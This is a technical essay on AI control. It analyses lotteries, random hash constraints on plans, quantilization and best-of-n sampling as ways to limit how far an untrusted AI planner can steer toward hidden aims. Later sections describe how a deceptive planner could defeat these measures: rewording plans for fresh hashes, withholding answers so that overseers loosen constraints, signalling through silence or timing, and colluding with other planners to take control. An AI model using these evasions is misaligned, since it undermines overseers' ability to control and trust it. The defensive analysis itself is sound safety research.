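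A lottery excludes good reasons as well as bad ones, an objection Stone accepts. Vermeule (2012), reviewing Stone's book *The Luck of the Draw*, separates two situations. If several people have equal claims to something they can't share, no good reasons remain for choosing among them, so a lottery excludes none. If good and bad reasons are both present, a lottery is worthwhile only when the bad ones would do more harm than the good ones would do good, which depends on the case.

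In the running example, a uniform draw lowers the average score by about 16 points compared with a planner that chooses freely, and it cuts the probability of serving the hidden aim by 99 percentage points. The draw is worth using if the users would give up more than about 16 points to prevent the plan from serving that aim.

Raising the minimum score for entry improves the pool before the draw. If only plans scoring at least 90 enter, the average score rises to 95, and the planner's chance of getting one of its favourites stays at about 0.78%, as long as those favourites are scattered at random among the scores. Quantilization also weights the draw by a trusted distribution. None of these methods makes the approved plans themselves safe.

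Vermeule adds a situation he thinks Stone doesn't clearly identify, in which people who disagree about what counts as a good reason may all accept a lottery as their second choice. Hospital departments that can't agree on how to weigh price against image quality might still agree on acceptable limits for each, then draw lots among the options that meet them. The lottery also takes some power away from whoever would have set the weights.

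### Research funders that draw lots

Several research funders now review proposals and then draw lots among those above a quality bar. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany first did this in 2017 for "Experiment!", a programme for unconventional ideas. It shortlisted 119 of 594 applications, the jury approved 17 directly, and all 85 eligible applications went into a lottery drum. Knoke explains in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that these 85 included the jury's choices, and that staff drew the same number of applications as the jury had picked. The foundation's legal adviser supervised the draw.

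The jury and the draw chose from the same pool, so comparing their projects gives a rough test of how much the excluded reasons improved the selection. Ulrike Bischler, who ran the programme, reports that 60% of the projects in each group produced publications, and that the groups did not differ in patent applications. The jury's further judgement therefore seems to have added little once a proposal had passed the bar. But publications and patent applications are crude measures of quality, and with only 15 to 20 jury choices in a round, the groups were too small to show whether juries are better at finding the occasional major discovery.

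The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) describes a simpler design for grants of up to £10,000. Reviewers decide only whether each application meets the standard, and a random draw selects which of the passing applications get grants. About 60% of applications usually pass. In the 2025 round, the academy made 212 awards from 1,200 applications. If the usual 60% passed, each passing application had about a 29% chance of an award. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet have enough data on the research that the grants produced.

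Applications to the scheme rose by about 70%, from around 600 a round to more than 1,100, after the academy introduced the draw. Scholars from under-represented groups won a larger share of the awards, but they also made up a larger share of the applicants. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage went from 13% to 19% of applications and from 11% to 17% of awards. So the composition of the pool can change the results even if the draw is fair. Human applicants have to spend time on every proposal, which discourages them from flooding the pool, whereas an AI planner could write thousands with little effort.

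The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme offers small grants for risky research and made 107 awards from 1,135 applications between 2020 and 2025. Reviewers don't see the applicants' names. A jury recommends some proposals for immediate funding and marks others as worthy of funding. The fund's board then draws a similar number from the second group by picking sealed letters. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, found no systematic difference in short-term citations between the programme's projects and the fund's conventional ones, although the programme's results varied more. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the draw, because the programme also gives smaller grants and asks for riskier ideas. The draw was acceptable to 81% of the winners who answered the question and 57% of the unsuccessful applicants.

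Vingre and colleagues also report that, among proposals in the lottery, applicants whose earlier work combined fields in unusual ways were more likely to win, and applicants with heavily cited work were less likely to. An increase of one standard deviation in the first measure raised the chance of funding by about 11 percentage points, and the same increase in the second lowered it by about 16. A fair draw shouldn't produce this pattern. In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre takes it as evidence that the lottery changes what gets funded.

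A fair draw stops citations from helping an applicant, but it also stops them from hurting the applicant's chances. The pattern may be a coincidence, or it may come from how the analysis separated the lottery cases from the others. If neither explains it, the draw was not fair, and outsiders can't check because the letters are sealed. An auditor can look for the same warning sign in repeated draws among plans. Over many fair draws, each manufacturer's plans should win about as often as their share of each pool implies.

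## Random constraints on what an untrusted planner may submit

A random draw needs a list of plans, and a planner that supplies the list can leave plans out. If a task has a trillion acceptable plans, nobody can list them all. In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Simon Fischer proposes randomly ruling out almost all acceptable plans before the planner starts searching. The planner may then submit any acceptable plan that remains. If the plans it would otherwise submit are rare, the random selection has probably eliminated them all.

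This works without a list because a hash function assigns a number to every possible text, including those nobody has written. People randomly choose a hash function with values from 0 to m − 1, and accept a plan only if it passes review and has a hash of 0. If m is 1,000, about one acceptable plan in a thousand will have a hash of 0. Anyone can quickly check a submitted plan's hash, and nobody has to prove anything about the other plans. Fischer took the idea from proof of work, the puzzles that blockchains use, and calls it "proof-of-optimization".

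When a plan is drawn at random from a list, the planner must not know the random number until the list is final. With a hash constraint, the planner has to know the function so that it can search for a plan that satisfies it. People therefore have to fix everything else before revealing the function: the format of the plans, the names used in them and the standard for approval. A planner that can still rename a supplier, or persuade the reviewer to lower the standard, may be able to submit a favoured plan that the constraint had ruled out.

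### Hash functions that are random enough

A completely random function would need a separate random number for every possible text, which is 2¹⁰⁰ numbers for plans of 100 bits. Fischer's method needs only a strongly universal family of functions. This means that for any two different texts x and y, and any two values u and v, a function h drawn at random from the family satisfies

P(h(x) = u and h(y) = v) = 1/m²

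Each text is then equally likely to get any hash value, and one text's hash gives no information about any other single text's hash. The hashes of three or more texts may still depend on one another.

*High Speed Hashing for Integers and Strings* (Thorup, 2015) describes a simple family of hash functions. Each text has a number x, counting from 0, and its hash h(x) is the remainder when ax + b is divided by p. Here p is a prime at least as large as the number of texts, and a and b are picked at random from 0 to p − 1. With seven texts and p = 7, there are 49 choices of a and b. Each text gets a hash of 0 under seven of them, and any two texts both get 0 under exactly one, as the definition requires.

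*Proof of Valiant-Vazirani, Counting* (Bun, 2023) uses a family that is easier to picture. For binary plans, m = 2²⁵ amounts to 25 parity conditions. Each condition requires the number of ones in a random subset of the plan's bits to be odd or even, depending on a coin toss. About half of all plans meet each condition. For a 100-bit plan, 2,525 random bits define all 25 conditions.

Some hash families guarantee only that two texts rarely share a hash, which isn't enough. Thorup gives one that always assigns 0 to the text numbered 0, so anyone who could give a favourite plan that number could make it pass every time. There is little reason to take this risk, since *Strongly universal string hashing is fast* (2012) finds that strongly universal functions can be computed as quickly as common ones, apart from the time needed to generate the random numbers.

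### How many plans survive

As before, S is the set of acceptable plans and D the set of dangerous ones among them. Their sizes are |S| and |D|. Each plan in D has a 1/m chance of surviving. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

P(a dangerous plan survives) ≤ |D|/m

The average number of acceptable survivors is μ = |S|/m. The average alone doesn't rule out a large chance that nothing survives, and this is where the condition on pairs matters. Count 1 for each plan that survives and 0 for each that doesn't. Each count has a variance of (1/m)(1 − 1/m), which is less than 1/m. Because any two counts are independent, their variances add up, to a total below |S|/m = μ. Chebyshev's inequality says that a quantity lies a distance t or more from its average with a probability of at most its variance divided by t². Having no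 survivors means being a distance μ from the average, so

P(no acceptable plan survives) ≤ μ/μ² = m/|S|

Suppose a task has 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) acceptable plans, of which 2¹⁰ (1,024) are dangerous. The table gives the results for four values of m.

| m | Average survivors | Bits of choice left | Chance that a dangerous plan survives | Chance that no plan survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁵ | 34 million | 25 | at most 1 in 32 | at most 1 in 34 million |
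| 2²⁵ | 32,768 | 15 | at most 1 in 32,768 | at most 1 in 32,768 |
| 2³² | 256 | 8 | at most 1 in 4 million | at most 1 in 256 |
| 2³⁸ | 4 | 2 | at most 1 in 268 million | at most 1 in 4 |

With m = 2²⁵, both chances of failure are at most 2⁻¹⁵, but the planner still chooses among about 32,768 plans. This choice is harmless if very few plans serve each aim worth worrying about. But if one acceptable plan in 128 serves a hidden aim, as in the running example, then about 256 of the remaining plans serve it, and the planner can submit any of them.

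The first inequality holds for any set of favourites, dangerous or not. A fair draw would pick one of F favourites with probability F/|S|. The chance that at least one of them survives is at most F/m, which is μ times as large. So if four plans survive on average, the planner can at most quadruple its chance of submitting a favourite. In the 1,024-plan example with eight favourites, m = 256 leaves about four plans and limits the chance that a favourite survives to 3.1%, compared with 0.78% in a fair draw. With m = 32, the limit is 25%.

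Random constraints also affect how much a planner can do with one bit of choice. In the discussion of Fischer's post, one commenter imagines a planner using that bit to choose between two respectable databases, one of which users often leave with a default password. Another commenter replies, and Fischer agrees, that two surviving plans don't give the planner this choice, because both are random and the planner can't decide how they differ. But if half of all acceptable plans use the weaker database, at least one of two random survivors would use it 75% of the time, so the planner could pick it more often than the 50% expected from a single random plan.

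### Leaving a single plan

Fischer notes that setting m close to |S| turns the method into an approximate uniform draw from the acceptable plans, which is a simple case of quantilization. Every plan has the same chance of surviving, and if only one does, the planner has no choice. But with a completely random function and m = |S|, there is a 37% chance of exactly one survivor, a 37% chance of none, and a 26% chance of two or more.

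Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani used the same constraint in 1986 to study whether search problems become easier when they have at most one solution. They needed a way to turn a problem with many solutions into one with a single solution. In Bun's version of the proof, the chance that a particular plan is the only survivor is at least its chance of surviving, 1/m, minus the chance that it survives together with another, which is at most (|S| − 1)/m². Adding this up over all the plans gives

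P(exactly one survives) ≥ |S| × (1/m − (|S| − 1)/m²)

If m is between two and four times |S|, the result is at least 1/8. Valiant and Vazirani couldn't assume |S| was known, so their procedure picks a power of two at random. Solutions of n bits leave n powers to choose from, which lowers the guaranteed chance of success to 1/(8n), or 1 in 800 for a 100-bit plan.

Dell, Kabanets and colleagues (2011) proved in *Is Valiant–Vazirani's Isolation Probability Improvable?* that this is close to the limit. If a procedure chooses its constraints without looking at the problem, its guaranteed chance of leaving exactly one solution must shrink at least as fast as 1/n. If an efficient procedure that does look at the problem could succeed more than two-thirds of the time, small circuits could solve every problem in NP, contrary to a central belief of complexity theory. Hash constraints are therefore likely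 either to leave the planner some choice or to carry a substantial risk of ruling out every plan.

A more dependable method is to add just enough constraints to leave a small group of solutions, list them all and pick one at random. UniGen, a program described by Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2014) in *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator*, does this for problems written as logical formulas. It estimates the number of solutions, then adds enough parity conditions to reduce them to a small group. In their tests, the guarantee allowed any one solution to be picked up to about seven times as often as its fair share, or 2.8 bits of bias. The actual results were much better, and for a problem with 16,384 solutions, four million draws were hard to tell apart from uniform ones.

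UniGen relies on its own solver to list every survivor. An untrusted planner doing this could leave some out, so it would also have to prove that its list is complete.

### Choosing m without knowing the numbers

m has to be well above |D| to be safe and below |S| to leave a plan, but nobody knows either number. Fischer says it isn't clear how to choose m in practice, but expects a wide range of values to work, because dangerous plans should be many orders of magnitude rarer than acceptable ones. Fischer suggests estimating |S| from easier problems of the same kind whose solutions are known. To estimate |D|, people could ask the planner for dangerous plans and lower m until one appears, discarding any they get.

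The second suggestion relies on the planner to reveal the plans it has the most reason to hide. If it withholds them, people will underestimate D and choose an m that is too low.

*Lecture 20* (2025), from a course at the University of Illinois Chicago, explains an established protocol by Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser for getting partly trustworthy evidence about the size of a set from an untrusted source. For each challenge, the checker picks a random hash function and target value, and the other party has to produce a member of the set that hashes to that value. Suppose there are 2⁴² possible hash values. If the set has 2⁴⁰ members, a suitable one exists for at least 21.9% of the challenges. If it has only 2³⁹, one exists for at most 12.5%. A few hundred challenges are enough to distinguish these cases.

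The other party can't make a small set look large, because it can't produce members that don't exist, but it can make a large set look small by not answering. If a planner understates |S| this way, people again choose a lower m than they could have, so silence about either set leaves the planner with more plans to choose from.

*Approximate Lower Bound Arguments* (Chaidos, Kiayias et al., 2024) greatly reduced the number of examples such a proof needs. Someone who holds a large collection can show that it has more than half its claimed size by presenting roughly 135 items, with a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of successful cheating. Human judges can even evaluate the items, provided their standard doesn't depend on the random numbers. But the prover must hold the whole collection, which is unrealistic for a trillion plans.

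Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, prevent errors in both directions when a logical formula defines which solutions are acceptable. A trusted source supplies the random bits, and an untrusted program does the counting, as follows:

1. The program adds parity conditions until fewer than a fixed number of solutions remain, for example 73.
2. It lists all the solutions that remain and proves that there are no others.
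3. It also shows that at least 73 remained before it added the last condition.
4. A separate checker verifies all of this and multiplies the number of listed solutions by 2 for each condition.
5. The final estimate is the median of several such rounds.

For a toy problem with 180 solutions, the certified estimate was 184. The limit on the probability of accepting a wrong count holds no matter how the untrusted program behaves. In a large set of tests, the checker, given the same time and memory limits as the counter, fully verified 84.7% of the problems for which the counter had produced certificates. The work also uncovered previously unreported faults in the existing counter, including slightly biased random bits.

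A planner that met the same standard couldn't hide surviving plans, and a public beacon could then pick one from its list. But this requires a formula for what is acceptable, and a human reviewer's judgement isn't a formula. The method also can't count the dangerous plans, because that would require a formula that identifies them, and people who had one could simply reject those plans.

### A harder search

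Adding a random constraint makes a plan harder to find. If a planner found one acceptable plan a second and checked the hash of each, it would need a little over a year on average to find one that meets the constraint with m = 2²⁵, and about 8,700 years with m = 2³⁸. A good solver can do better by building the parity conditions into its search. It couldn't do this with a cryptographic hash function, so it helps that Fischer's method doesn't need one.

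Even with simple conditions, the search can be slow. Dudek, Meel and Vardi (2017) found in *The Hard Problems Are Almost Everywhere For Random CNF-XOR Formulas* that a leading solver's running time grew exponentially with problem size on random formulas with parity conditions. Practical problems usually have more structure than random ones, which a solver can exploit. Chakraborty and colleagues applied the conditions only to variables that determine all the others. In their largest test, 31 of the 486,193 variables were enough, and UniGen took about 13 minutes per solution.

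Guaranteeing nearly uniform samples is still slow. *CSB* (2026), a tool for problems stated in fixed-length binary numbers, produced almost uniform samples for 641 of 661 test problems, in 284 seconds on average. A mode with weaker standards handled 660 of them and took 6.6 seconds.

Fischer answers that the extra work may not be a problem, because the full method is meant to be safe even against an all-powerful planner. Against a weaker one, people could use a smaller m. A few dangerous plans might survive, but they could be too hard for that planner to find. This assumes that as m rises, dangerous plans become harder to find at least as quickly as acceptable ones do, which Fischer hasn't examined in detail. One commenter points out that extra constraints may also force people to train a stronger system than the original task required.

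### Fresh hashes from new wording

A planner can get a new hash for the same plan by rewording it. If the plan's text has 25 places with two equally good phrasings each, the planner can write it in 2²⁵ ways. If m is also 2²⁵, the chance that at least one version hashes to 0 is about 63%, so a planner with only one dangerous plan could probably get it through.

The proof still holds, because S and D are sets of texts and each wording counts separately. If every plan had equally many wordings, both sets would grow by the same factor, and raising m by that factor would restore the protection. But a planner can pad its preferred plans more than others, and people who choose m by counting plans will set it far too low. They should therefore require plans to be in a standard form before computing the hash.

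Cryptographers face the same problem when proving that many people have signed a document. If one key can produce several valid signatures for the same document, a few signers can try different ones until the hashes meet the proof's requirements, making it look as if many people signed. Chaidos and colleagues call this "grinding", and their method for signatures normally requires each key to have only one valid signature per message.

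Plans with small real differences still get separate hashes. To avoid this, people can compute the hash only from the decisions that matter, such as the supplier and the site. Certified counters can already do this by treating solutions as one if they agree on a chosen set of variables. The planner can still freely choose everything outside the hash, so someone has to decide whether those details are harmless.

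### Answering by staying silent

The planner can decline to submit anything, however strict the constraint is. If three plans meet the constraint, it has four options, and if only one does, it still has one bit of choice. One commenter on Fischer's post describes this as a channel of one bit per question and thinks a kilobyte of such answers might be enough to conquer the world. Fischer agrees and adds that the channel could carry more information if the planner can trick people into asking many questions or changing the questions they ask. The planner could also send information through the timing of its answers, which people can prevent by releasing every result after the same delay.

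The planner gains most from staying silent if people respond by lowering m. They can't tell whether no plan survived, the search was too hard or the planner withheld an answer. Another commenter suggests starting with a huge m and reducing it slowly, so that the first answer comes when very few plans survive and the planner has only a couple of bits of choice. Fischer warns that a deceptive planner would keep waiting. In the trillion-plan example, an honest and very capable planner would answer when m was near 2⁴⁰. A deceptive one could stay silent for another 30 halvings, until m reached about 2¹⁰ and one of the 1,024 dangerous plans was likely to survive.

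People should therefore set the lowest m they will accept before the first attempt, and keep the same hash function throughout. *Regular and almost universal hashing* (2016) notes that the first few bits of a strongly universal hash are also strongly universal if the number of values is a power of two, so people can halve m by dropping one parity condition. Every earlier survivor remains, so the risk over the whole process is the risk at the final value of m. If they stop at 2²⁵, it is at most 1 in 32,768. With a new function for each attempt, dangerous plans would get another chance to pass each time, and after 1,000 attempts with m = 2²⁵ the upper bound on the risk would be about 3%. A minimum doesn't protect against more common favourites, because the planner can still get its 15 bits of choice by waiting until m reaches 2²⁵.

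Fischer's main defence is to give the task to several planners and compare the results. If one submits a surviving plan after another submitted nothing, the second was either less capable or holding back, and people can retrain or discard it. One planner that is able and willing to answer is enough, because anyone can check its plan. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a similar method for outsourced computing, which gives the correct result as long as one server is honest. Unlike an honest server, which can always finish its computation, an honest planner may fail to find a plan that exists.

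The comparison also fails if all capable planners stay silent on the same questions, which they could do without communicating. As Fischer explains, each might reason that systems like itself should refuse a certain kind of problem so that people relax the constraint. One commenter wonders whether newly trained planners might cooperate even with discarded ones, as part of a long-term plan to take control and reward all the planners.

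Fischer replies that this would take a kind of perfect coordination. For every type of question, the planners would have to predict whether people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, already know an answer or roughly how many acceptable plans exist. A wrong guess would expose them. People can make guessing harder by mixing in tasks for which they have secretly found a surviving plan. But they can do this only for tasks they can solve without the planner, and a planner that recognises those tasks could answer them honestly and stay silent on the rest.

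## Quantilization: drawing from the best fraction of trusted plans

A random constraint treats all acceptable plans alike, including those no person would propose. Quantilization instead starts from plans that people have some reason to trust, such as those a hospital's own staff would write, and draws at random from the best-scoring fraction of them. The size of that fraction limits how many times likelier any plan can become than it was among the trusted plans, however high it scores.

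### The rule and its bound

Jessica Taylor's method uses a score, a fraction q, and a base distribution γ, which gives every plan a probability. A q-quantilizer takes plans in order from the highest score down until their base probabilities add up to q. It then draws one of those plans at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. If the last plan takes the total past q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts.

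Suppose hospital staff buying scanners would choose among five plans with the probabilities in the "Base" column. The last three columns give the probabilities under two quantilizers and a rule that always picks the highest-scoring plan.

| Plan | Score | Base | q = 0.2 | q = 0.1 | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 70 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 85 | 12% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
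| D | 90 | 7% | 35% | 70% | 0% |
| E | 99 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| Average score | | 68 | 87 | 90 | 99 |

With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the staff. As q approaches 0, it gets closer to always choosing the best-scoring plan that the staff might have chosen.

Suppose plan E scores so well because its supplier skipped a safety test. This will cost the hospital €10 million, which the score doesn't include. The staff would choose E 1% of the time, so their expected hidden cost is €100,000. It rises to €500,000 with q = 0.2, to €1 million with q = 0.1, and to €10 million if the top-scoring plan is always chosen.

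The general bound takes two lines to prove. The plans in the top fraction have a total base probability of q, and dividing by q scales that total up to 1. Every other plan gets zero. So the quantilizer's probability Q(a) for any plan a satisfies

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

If c(a) is the hidden cost of plan a, and no hidden cost is negative, multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a)

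The expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution, even if nobody knows what the harm is or which plans cause it.

The same argument limits how much a quantilizer can steer toward a hidden aim. If there is a 1% chance that the staff would choose a plan that serves the aim, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 10% chance of choosing one, even if every such plan has a top score. In bits, the limit on steering is log₂(1/q), which is about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for q = 0.01.

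### Why a fixed choice has no such guarantee

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same protection gets a higher average score. Suppose a rule guarantees that the expected hidden cost will never exceed 1/q times the base's, whatever the cost turns out to be. The whole cost might lie in a single plan, so the rule can't give any plan more than 1/q times its probability under the base. A quantilizer gets the highest average score possible under that cap because it gives the best-scoring plan as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

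A rule that always chooses plan a can have an expected loss 1/γ(a) times that of the base distribution. That factor is 100 for plan E, and it is a million for any plan if the base distribution makes a million plans equally likely. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, points out that when plans vary continuously, each has a base probability of zero, so the possible loss from a fixed choice has no limit.

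This also applies to rules that penalize unusual plans, because the winner still gets all the probability. A designer might subtract points from a plan for being rare in the base distribution and then choose the plan with the highest total. With a mild penalty, plan E still wins. A stronger penalty makes D the winner, but the hidden harm could be in D instead, where the factor is 14.

The canonical outputs in earlier sections also lack this guarantee because they are fixed choices. The worst case is realistic for a rule that takes the highest score, because errors that raise a plan's score make it more likely to be chosen. It is much less realistic for a tie-breaking hash that nobody could tailor a plan to.

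### What the hidden costs have to be like

The bound assumes that the score leaves out only costs. Carey makes the assumption explicit by splitting a plan's true value into its score U and a hidden part I, which may be good or bad. The base distribution has to be adequate in the sense that the hidden part averages no worse than −k among its plans. In other words, a teacher may forget to mention something in the score, but must usually get it right in practice. If the hidden part is never positive, then

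average true value ≥ average score − k/q

Hidden benefits weaken this guarantee. If the hidden part can be as high as +c, the guaranteed value falls by a further c(1 − q)/q. For example, suppose nine-tenths of the staff's plans have a hidden benefit of 1, and the top-scoring tenth have a hidden cost of 9. The hidden effects average zero across the base distribution, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 incurs the hidden cost of 9 every time. MIRI similarly notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly.

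Carey then asks which rule has the best guarantee under other assumptions. Suppose the scores of the staff's plans are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and k is 0.5.

If hidden losses never exceed 10 but hidden benefits have no limit, taking the top-scoring plan guarantees 100 − 10 = 90. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an average score of 95 but guarantees only 85, because all its plans might have the full hidden loss. Imitation guarantees 49.5. If hidden losses can reach 60, the guarantees are 40 for the top-scoring plan, 35 for the quantilizer and still 49.5 for imitation. Here, the better of the top-scoring plan and imitation always guarantees at least as much as the quantilizer.

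If hidden losses and benefits are both unlimited, only imitating the staff has any guarantee. Any other rule is more likely than the staff to choose some plans, and those plans could be the disastrous ones.

Quantilization is therefore best suited to tasks where the score is more likely to overstate a plan's value than to understate it. A purchasing plan scored on price and delivery date fits fairly well, because most of what the score omits, such as poor maintenance or a weak contract, can only make the plan worse than it looks. A research programme fits badly, because much of its value may come from discoveries that no score accounts for in advance.

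### Choosing q

Lowering q raises the average score but multiplies the hidden harm. The next table uses the same scores from 0 to 100 and k = 0.5, and assumes the hidden part is never positive.

| q | Average score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 1 | 74 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 2.5 | 87.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.05 | 97.5 | 10 | 87.5 |
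| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400 |

The best choice is q = 0.1. Lowering q to 0.01 adds 4.5 points to the average score but leaves the guarantee no better than that of imitation. For evenly spread scores like these, the best q is √(k/50), so it doubles for people who think their staff's plans are four times as harmful. If the scores hardly differ, imitation is best, because selecting the top plans then barely raises the average score.

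It is hard to know k. Suppose a hospital has records of 3,000 comparable plans, none of which led to a disaster. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Quantilizing could raise that to 1 in 100 with q = 0.1, or to 1 in 10 with q = 0.01. To use q = 0.01 and show that the risk stays below 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need about 300,000 disaster-free records. For rare catastrophes, how small q can safely be therefore depends mostly on how much people know about the base distribution.

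### Choosing the base distribution

The usual proposal is to weight each plan by how likely a person would be to carry it out. In MIRI's example, a system told to reduce cancer might find that it could cut cancer deaths by giving people some other fatal illness. People almost never do this, so a quantilizer would almost never choose it, even if it scored well. For the same reason, a quantilizer would almost never hand the task to another system that maximizes the score without limit. A system that only has to reach a minimum score might hand the task over, because that is an effective way to reach the minimum.

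The base distribution has to spread its probability over a variety of plans. If one experienced buyer would choose the same plan 99% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 still chooses that plan at least 90% of the time. Collecting plans from many people helps, but a very broad distribution, such as random text, contains so few workable plans that even its top fraction is useless.

In practice, people can approximate a quantilizer by sampling:

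1. Draw m plans from the base distribution.
2. Score them all.
3. Pick one of the best j at random.

Each sampled plan has at most a 1/j chance of being picked, and a given plan turns up m × γ(a) times on average, so its chance of being carried out is at most (m/j) × γ(a). If staff write 100 plans and one is drawn from the best 10, the hidden cost is at most 10 times that of the staff's own plans. This bound doesn't require a model of how the staff behave. However, people have to write 100 plans to use one, and smaller values of q require more.

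### Quantilizing once or at every step

When a plan consists of several decisions, quantilizing each one in turn allows a factor of 1/q at every step, and these factors multiply. With q = 0.1, quantilizing five successive steps allows a factor of 10⁵ = 100,000, while quantilizing the whole plan once allows a factor of 10.

Suppose an intruder could get into the hospital's network only if the plan combined five particular options, such as a certain installer, a remote-access contract and a default password. Suppose also that the staff would choose each option 5% of the time, independently, so that all five would appear together in one plan in 3.2 million. If each option is in the top tenth for its step, quantilizing step by step can raise the probability of each option to 50%, and the probability of all five together to 1 in 32. Quantilizing complete plans keeps the probability of the combination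 to at most 1 in 320,000.

Quantilizing the whole plan is safer than quantilizing every step, but it lowers quality somewhat. If each step has scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the plan's score is their average, quantilizing every step gives an average of 95, whereas quantilizing the whole plan gives between 72 and 73. People could instead loosen the steps until the total factor is 10 by drawing from the best 63% at each step, but the average would then be only about 68. Drawing from whole plans therefore gives a higher average score for the same total factor.

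Step-by-step quantilization is acceptable when the harms of separate steps add up. If each step's expected harm is at most 10 times the base's, so is the total. It is dangerous when harm requires a combination of steps, and a planner with a hidden aim has reason to look for such combinations. For long sequences, the bound on these harms is too loose to be useful. If a language model quantilized every token of a 1,000-token plan, even with a very cautious q of 0.9, a harmful plan could be up to about 10⁴⁶ times as likely as under the base.

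### Best-of-n sampling

Companies that run language models often use a simpler method called best-of-n. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. This is the sampling procedure above with j = 1, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it would be if the model wrote only one.

Best-of-16 and a quantilizer with q = 1/16 therefore have the same maximum factor, but best-of-16 gets less for it. Its chosen answer is on average at the 94.1st percentile of the model's answers, against the 96.9th for the quantilizer. The reason is that best-of-n uses its full factor only at the very top of the range. In 36% of cases, none of the 16 answers falls in the top sixteenth, and the winner comes from lower down. Drawing more answers and picking at random among several of the best closes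 the gap:

| Method | Maximum factor | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Best of a random number of answers, 16 on average | 16 | 93.8 |
| Best of 16 | 16 | 94.1 |
| Random pick from the best 10 of 160 | 16 | 96.6 |
| Random pick from the best 100 of 1,600 | 16 | 96.8 |
| Exact quantilizer, q = 1/16 | 16 | 96.9 |

The first row is Best-of-Poisson, a method from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025). It looks worst here because it was designed for a different comparison. Most work on language models limits the average change from the original model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, rather than the largest change to any single answer. Best-of-31 has the same average percentile as the quantilizer, but its KL divergence is 3.6 bits instead of 4. Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats (0.01 bits) of the smallest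 divergence possible for its average score. The maximum factor matters more to people who fear a rare disaster, since the average change can be small even when the change to one answer is large.

Khalaf and colleagues also study a softened version, Soft Best-of-n. It picks among the n answers at random, with weights that grow exponentially with the score r:

weight = e^(λr)

If λ is 0, all n answers are equally likely. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With scores between 0 and 1, n = 16 and λ = 1, the maximum factor is about 2.5 instead of 16.

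### When a higher score stops helping

A reward model only estimates quality, so the answer with the highest score is often one it has overrated. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overvalued the item. As n grows, the highest score keeps rising, but the chosen answer's true quality can peak and then fall.

As a simple numerical example of the pattern, suppose an answer's true quality equals its percentile, except that the top 1% are worthless answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

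| Maximum factor (n or 1/q) | True quality, best-of-n | True quality, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 |
| 5 | 78 | 85 |
| 10 | 81 | 85 |
| 16 | 79 | 81 |
| 50 | 59 | 49 |
| 100 | 36 | 0 |

The quantilizer has the higher peak but then falls faster, because with q = 0.01 it draws only worthless answers. Its guarantee still holds, since worthless answers are exactly 100 times more likely than in the base distribution. A quantilizer with a badly chosen q can therefore do worse than best-of-n.

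Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, the average true quality has at most one turning point as the number of samples grows, which means a search for the best setting can't get stuck on a lesser peak. They call this result the inevitability of reward hacking, but the theorem also allows quality to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the best setting using a set of answers for which both the reward model's score and the true quality are known. In their experiments, it found the peak for best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. For Soft Best-of-n, they fixed n and tuned λ, but when n was small, no value of λ reached the peak, so the algorithm returned the best result available. Someone still has to measure the true quality of the answers HedgeTune uses, which is hard if they have flaws that reviewers miss.

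*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, rose and then fell under three versions of ordinary best-of-n as the number of sampled solutions grew. Accuracy kept improving under the researchers' own method, caution, which values uncertain options at the low end of what they might be worth, a principle known in reinforcement learning as pessimism. Caution makes the score harder to exploit, but only to the extent that it recognises the misleading answers as uncertain.

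Other kinds of search may have the same problem. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) notes that most methods that search through a tree of possible answers don't allow for errors in the reward.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a broader version of the argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI system pursuing a fixed objective based on outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractical amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. In their example of a coding agent for an electricity grid, an agent acting at random would struggle to get a code change accepted. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable, much as an intermediate q does.

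Carey tested quantilization in three video games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but its score rewarded leaning forwards. In another, a car had to reach a finish line, but scored points for being far to the right. The third was pinball, with a hidden penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey trained neural networks to copy either all the human games or only the top-scoring fraction, and compared them with systems that maximized the flawed score.

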